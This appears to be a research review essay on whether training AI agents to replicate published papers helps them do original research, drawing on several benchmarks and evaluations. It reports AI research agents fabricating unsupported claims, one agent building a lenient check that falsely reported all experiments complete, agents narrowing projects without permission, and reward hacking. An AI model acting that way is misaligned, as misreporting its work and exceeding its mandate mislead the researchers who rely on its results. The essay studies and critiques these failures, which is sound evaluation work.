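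How far a claim can be trusted depends on the evidence the judge examines, and a polished manuscript is weak evidence. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems structured summaries of eight award-winning 2025 papers, including their hypotheses, experimental designs and main findings. The systems then wrote their own papers. Nobody checked the experiments behind those papers, so this is not a replication test in the sense used for PaperBench.

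The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Gaddipati and colleagues excluded eight for being too short, and automated reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI system had written it. They found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

The automated and human reviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for significance, but only 0.29 for the overall rating. These correlations are very uncertain because they come from ten papers, all of which the automated reviewers had already accepted. The systems relied mostly on old models such as GPT-4o, so the 59% doesn't describe current agents.

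CycleResearcher, the cheapest system at $0.46 a paper, doesn't run experiments, so none of the experimental results in its papers can come from its own runs. Yet the human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system, and rated it slightly above the others. Some of its papers may have contained few experimental claims, since two of the eight original papers were position papers. But the result suggests that even experts looking for fabrication can miss it when they see only the text, which matters even with newer models.

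### How OpenAI has used the score

OpenAI has used PaperBench to help decide whether a new model could greatly speed up AI research. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it matches a strong mid-career research engineer. In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from PaperBench and three other tests that GPT-5.2 fell below this level.

OpenAI used only the ten PaperBench papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and did not let the model browse the web. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's best model on the test at that time. Scores on this subset can't be compared directly with the 21.0% from April 2025, because leaving out papers with large datasets may make the test easier and removing web access probably makes it harder.

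A low score is more useful for this decision than a high one. A research engineer should be able to rebuild a published method, so an agent that can't probably isn't ready to replace one. A high-scoring agent might still be poor at choosing what to investigate or explaining an unexpected failure. A low score may also understate an agent's ability. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound and that better prompts, better software or longer attempts could bring out more ability, as new prompts and software did for o1 on PaperBench.

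Another of the four tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, gave stronger grounds for ruling out the High level. It contains 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The agent gets the old code, logs and experimental data and has to find the cause. In December 2025, the best model solved 8% of them. These problems measure diagnosis, which a replication rubric rewards only indirectly.

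By March 2026, OpenAI had dropped PaperBench from this part of its assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists three tests for AI self-improvement: OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of machine-learning competitions, and Monorepo-Bench, in which an agent must change OpenAI's internal code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. Cost may have been a factor. The difficulty of relying on a language-model judge may have been another, since a program can check the results of the competitions and the hidden tests.

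OpenAI again concluded that GPT-5.4 was below the High level, and later concluded the same about GPT-5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models. One of those three, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 90.5% on Code-Dev in Qwen's tests. If OpenAI's assessment is right, an agent can earn about 90% of the credit for writing a paper's code and still fall short of a good mid-career research engineer.

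## Whether replicating known results teaches an agent to find new ones

Original research takes more skills than replication does. A researcher has to find a question worth answering, design an experiment that could answer it, get the experiment to run and decide what the result means, and will often have to give up and start again. An agent that replicates a paper practises only part of this:

| Part of original research | How much a replicating agent practises it |
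|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiments | Fully |
| Settling details that nobody has specified | Mostly, though the paper narrows the choices |
| Budgeting time and computing power | Mostly, but only on the scale of the task (an hour in Replica) |
| Designing an experiment that could answer the question | Partly, when it has to scale down the authors' design |
| Deciding what the evidence supports | Partly, since it knows the expected conclusion |
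| Abandoning a failed idea for a better one | Hardly, since it can change its code but not the paper's idea |
| Choosing a question | Hardly at all |
| Judging whether a result is new or important | Hardly at all |

An agent working from a published paper knows that someone got the method to work, or at least reported that they did. A researcher with a new idea doesn't know this, and that difference affects how each should respond when an experiment fails.

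Suppose an agent's first attempt at an experiment has a serious bug half the time. A bug always hides the effect, and a correct experiment always shows a real effect. The agent runs the experiment and sees no effect. If 90% of the effects in its training papers are real, there is still an 82% chance that this one is, so the agent should look for a bug. If only 10% of new ideas work, the same result lowers the chance that a new idea works to about 5%, and the agent should probably try something else.

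Training on famous papers nearly always rewards the agent for continuing to debug. In original research, the same habit could lead the agent to waste time on ideas that don't work, or to keep adjusting an experiment until the hoped-for pattern appears by chance.

### The argument that replication skills carry over

Falck and colleagues call replication the first step in "a curriculum of increasing underspecification towards innovation". They think the skills an agent uses to fill in a paper's missing details may be the same ones it needs to design its own experiments.

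They also prefer replication to the more common approach of having agents raise a score on a fixed benchmark because, in their view, the improvements agents find that way rarely carry over to other problems. An agent replicating a paper has no score to look at while it works, so it has to judge for itself whether an experiment is good enough, which is closer to a researcher's situation.

The comparison with human researchers, who often start by replicating existing results, is weaker support for the claim that replication teaches an agent to find new ones. Students also read widely, talk to supervisors and watch other people's projects fail, so we can't tell how much of their later ability comes from replication.

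Faraday's lead in scientific fields outside its training set suggests that its skills carry over to papers in new fields, but doesn't show whether they help with research that has no paper to replicate.

### Faraday on altered papers

To get closer to original work, Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on "imagined" replications of the ten papers that Claude had rewritten. They had picked the papers at random, five from the training set and five from the held-out set, and each supplied two tasks. One task keeps the claim but moves it to a different dataset or environment, such as testing the Adam optimiser on images of clothing instead of handwritten digits. The other keeps the setting and changes the claim.

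Faraday had a higher average rubric score than Codex with GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. Two equally good agents would almost never get such a lopsided result by chance, so the judge's scores clearly favored Faraday. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday "in a weak sense" also innovates better than a frontier model, but they warn that they never validated the judge on imagined tasks.

This is a serious gap, because some of the altered claims are probably false:

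| Source | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Training can become unstable without the bias-correction step | The step is unnecessary |
| Autoencoder | A neural network can reduce images of digits to two numbers and still keep the digits apart, while the standard linear method jumbles them | The network does no better than the linear method |
| Physics-informed network | A network that has learned the physics can jump a simulation forward in one huge step | The huge step fails and smears out a sharp shock |
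| Crystal model | Pre-training helps | Pre-training makes the model worse |
| Drug-screening model | The model barely generalises to untested proteins | It handles untested proteins as well as untested compounds |

Falck and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the altered claims or ran the experiments behind the altered figures. So where an original claim is right, the judge may be comparing the agent's work with a figure that no correct experiment could produce.

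All of the ten altered claims except the one about the drug-screening model also make the paper's method, or part of it, look less useful. An agent can often produce such a result by doing the work badly. A poorly trained autoencoder will jumble the digits, and a poorly trained physics network will smear out the shock. On these tasks, careful work could make an agent's figure match the target less closely. The judge can still lower the implementation score, but only if it detects that weak training produced a figure matching its reference.

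The three published rubrics don't cover an agent that runs the experiment properly, finds the opposite of the claim and reports it. None of them is for an altered task. All three give no credit for the claim if the agent gets a contradictory result and doesn't acknowledge it, but they allow full marks for some shortfalls that the agent reports openly.

Such an agent might get full marks for implementation, effort and integrity, and half marks for a figure with the right layout but the wrong curves. Its total would be between 70% and 90%, depending on how the judge scored the claim. An agent that searched for conditions under which the false claim seemed to hold could score 100% if the judge didn't object.

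The ten tasks that change only the dataset are more reasonable, because the claim may well hold on the new data. But they are very close to ordinary replication, since the agent still receives the claim, the method and a description of the figure. The 19 wins are good evidence that Faraday's lead in the judge's scores doesn't depend on remembering published figures, but much weaker evidence that it can innovate.

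A builder could improve the test by running each altered experiment first and hiding the result from the agent. For example, Adam's bias-correction step matters only at some settings, so the builder could choose settings where omitting it makes no difference. The grader would have the answer, but the agent would need to find it and couldn't rely on the paper's conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues list an existing environment, ResearchGym, that goes some way towards this. It gives agents the data, baselines and test code from five recent papers but hides the methods, so the agents have to develop their own.

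### Training a model to plan research

Published papers can also be used to train planning, a skill that replication exercises much less. In work done at Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a research plan for a given goal (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*). One language model read each paper and wrote up to three candidate tasks, and a second model chose the best. Each task has a ten-item rubric, a reference solution and a goal that describes the problem the paper's authors faced. The machine-learning papers alone yielded 6,872 training goals, none written by a human.

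The main model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained with GRPO. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans using a rubric that the model in training could not see. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which require, for example, a specific solution without overlooked flaws. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, so the researchers limited the length of the plan but not the length of the reasoning before it.

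Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues also tested the method on medical papers and on recent preprints from other fields. There, a panel of frontier models scored the trained models' plans 12 to 22% higher than the original model's. Training on one field also improved plans in others.

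The experts' preference is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to write better plans from rubrics drawn from papers. But nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that impresses an expert may still fail. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Si and colleagues in which most of the apparent novelty of AI-written research ideas disappeared once people executed them.

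The rubrics may also reward a model for guessing what the authors did. One goal is to design an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, so a good plan that took another approach would lose credit. This requirement isn't stated in the goal and presumably comes from the authors' own solution.

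The model doesn't learn to choose a question either. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. Every goal came from a finished paper, so each had an answer that the paper's authors thought worth reporting.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't yet public and carries out the whole project. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

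One question was whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when one kind of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open agent program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, and full internet access. It could also get its drafts reviewed by a second copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools.

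The authors of both original papers rejected the agent's work:

| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This was better than expected, since 9 of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

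The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong mainly after those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring problems:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. After a few methods failed, the detector agent argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".
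- They responded to criticism without much creativity. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when a project was failing. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.
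- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which would normally mean rejection without review.

The researchers then repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. Most of them appeared again. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method properly. It did find a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

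#### How much two rejections can tell us

Two papers are a very small sample, and the repeat covered only one of them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The personas reviewer complained in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but the agent had only the question to work from and could hardly have known what that point was.

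The setup may also have hurt the agents' performance. They had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. The OpenClaw bug also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each reset erased some of that agent's working memory.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. The reviews contain specific scientific criticisms, and the scores are so low that a modest bias would probably not have changed either decision.

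The study's main limitation on the question of transfer is that it included no agent known to have been trained on replication. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much replication practice Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had in training. The results show which skills those agents lacked, but not whether practicing replication would have taught them those skills.

### Fifteen open problems from working scientists

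Lee and colleagues tested more agents, including newer ones, and made the task easier in some respects. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also specified what would count as success. The agents received the proposed direction, these criteria, and the original paper with its code and data. They had no time limit and up to five further chances to review and improve their work.

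These agents didn't have to choose a question or guess the standard for success. But in about half the projects they still had to work out which experiment could answer the question, for example when looking for the point at which a method stops working.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Five of the agents show the range of results:

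| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Criteria for the follow-up met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |

The zero success rate understates how well the agents did, because a submission failed if it missed a single criterion. In 128 cases, the agent left out required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. These records help people check the work, but an agent could make a real discovery without them.

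83 submissions missed targets that the scientist had set. Some of the misses may reflect unreachable targets rather than the agents' ability, because nobody has solved these problems. The judge, GPT-6-Astra, also came first as an agent, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 problems, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the same model. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented evidence to support a more attractive conclusion, while Lee and colleagues also counted accidental errors, such as a paper that described the method differently from the code. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or misreported results before they reached the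 final draft.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its program ran them at only one size. The agent then built its completion check from the program's list of runs instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

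In 34 of the logs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method had missed the data-efficiency target and had done worse on all three materials in a transfer test, but it wrote the paper anyway. Kirgis and colleagues observed very similar behaviour. In 21 logs, the agent reduced the scope of the project without permission.

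### Would replication training have fixed these problems?

Replication might teach agents to avoid some of these problems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran weak experiments, stopped with much of their budget unspent, and gave up on their most ambitious ideas after very little evidence. Replication rewards persistence, which could help here. Faraday's advantage over its rivals was largely in experimental effort, and its best rollouts included repeated runs and conditions that the rivals had left out. An agent with those habits might have tested the six detector ideas more thoroughly before rejecting them.

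But working longer wouldn't necessarily help an agent do better. Lee and colleagues found no sign that a given agent did better on problems where it spent more time.

Replica could also teach habits that cause trouble in open research. Its agents have an hour, so they learn to run a smaller version of the experiment, explain what they changed and report any mismatch honestly. These habits are right under Replica's rules, but in a project lasting days or weeks they could lead an agent to shrink the task or document a failure when it should keep working, which is the behaviour Lee and colleagues criticise. A builder could reduce this risk by varying the time limits so that scaling down is sometimes the wrong choice.

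Replication would probably help least with deciding that a whole project is no longer worth pursuing and finding a better one. In Replica, an agent that gave up on the paper's idea would have failed the task.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They don't discuss replication training. Replication falls somewhere between the two kinds of task, because a short program usually can't grade it but the grader knows what result to expect. If the chasm comes from training agents on problems with known answers, more replication training may mainly make agents better at replicating.

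Falck and colleagues would answer that the important difference between replication and original research is how much of the task someone has specified in advance, and that replication still leaves a lot for the agent to work out. In their view, builders can keep removing information until the task becomes original research.

Lee and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism about open-ended work in general, because newer models did better on the follow-ups. Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% of the criteria, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-6-Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. But partial credit can rise without a matching rise in finished discoveries, and we don't know whether any of the improvement came from replication training.

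Skills learned from replication will probably transfer partly to original research. Replication should make an agent better at running experiments once it has a reasonable question, and original research involves a lot of experimental work. There is little reason yet to expect replication to teach an agent which questions matter. Agents trained this way may still speed up research, because people could choose the questions and leave the experiments to them.

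Another possibility is to train agents on research judgement directly. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the reward, since the reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts. But both drafts deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would give unpublished research questions to the same model with and without replication training. Faraday and the original Qwen3.6-27B are already such a pair. Both can use the same tools and version of Codex, so they would differ only in their training.

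Ideally, the comparison would also include a third version of Qwen, trained for just as long on ordinary programming tasks, because any long course of reinforcement learning might teach a model to use its tools properly and finish its work. If the programming version did as well as Faraday on new questions, there would be no reason to attribute Faraday's performance to replication in particular.

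Researchers could recruit authors with unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and have each author rank the agents' work without knowing which model produced it. Another expert who has no answer of their own to the research question should also rank the work, since authors may favour the approach they took. The agents should be free to report that they found nothing worth publishing, so that the test doesn't reward them for presenting a failure as a success.

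The test would need many more than two questions. If reviewers preferred the replication-trained model's work on 70% of questions, about 50 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they preferred it on only 60%, the test would need about 200. At $3,000 per attempt, comparing two models on 50 questions would cost $300,000 in model calls, excluding graphics processors and reviewers.

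The questions would also have to be small enough for Faraday to handle. It keeps its whole history in its context window and cannot condense it, which Falck and colleagues estimate limits it to about eight hours of work. A six-day project would need different software for both models.

Overall grades wouldn't show which skills had improved, so the researchers should also examine the logs. They could record how many different approaches each agent tested properly, whether it started again after a failure, and how well its conclusions matched its evidence. If Faraday ran better experiments but abandoned bad projects no more often than the original Qwen, that would support the case for partial transfer.

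As a first step, researchers could run Faraday and the original Qwen several times on each of the 15 problems that Lee and colleagues have released, along with their grading materials. This would cost far less than a new set of shadow evaluations. Fifteen problems could reveal only a large difference between the models, and people would still need to check the judge's grades. But it would be the first direct comparison of how a model performs on unsolved problems before and after replication training.
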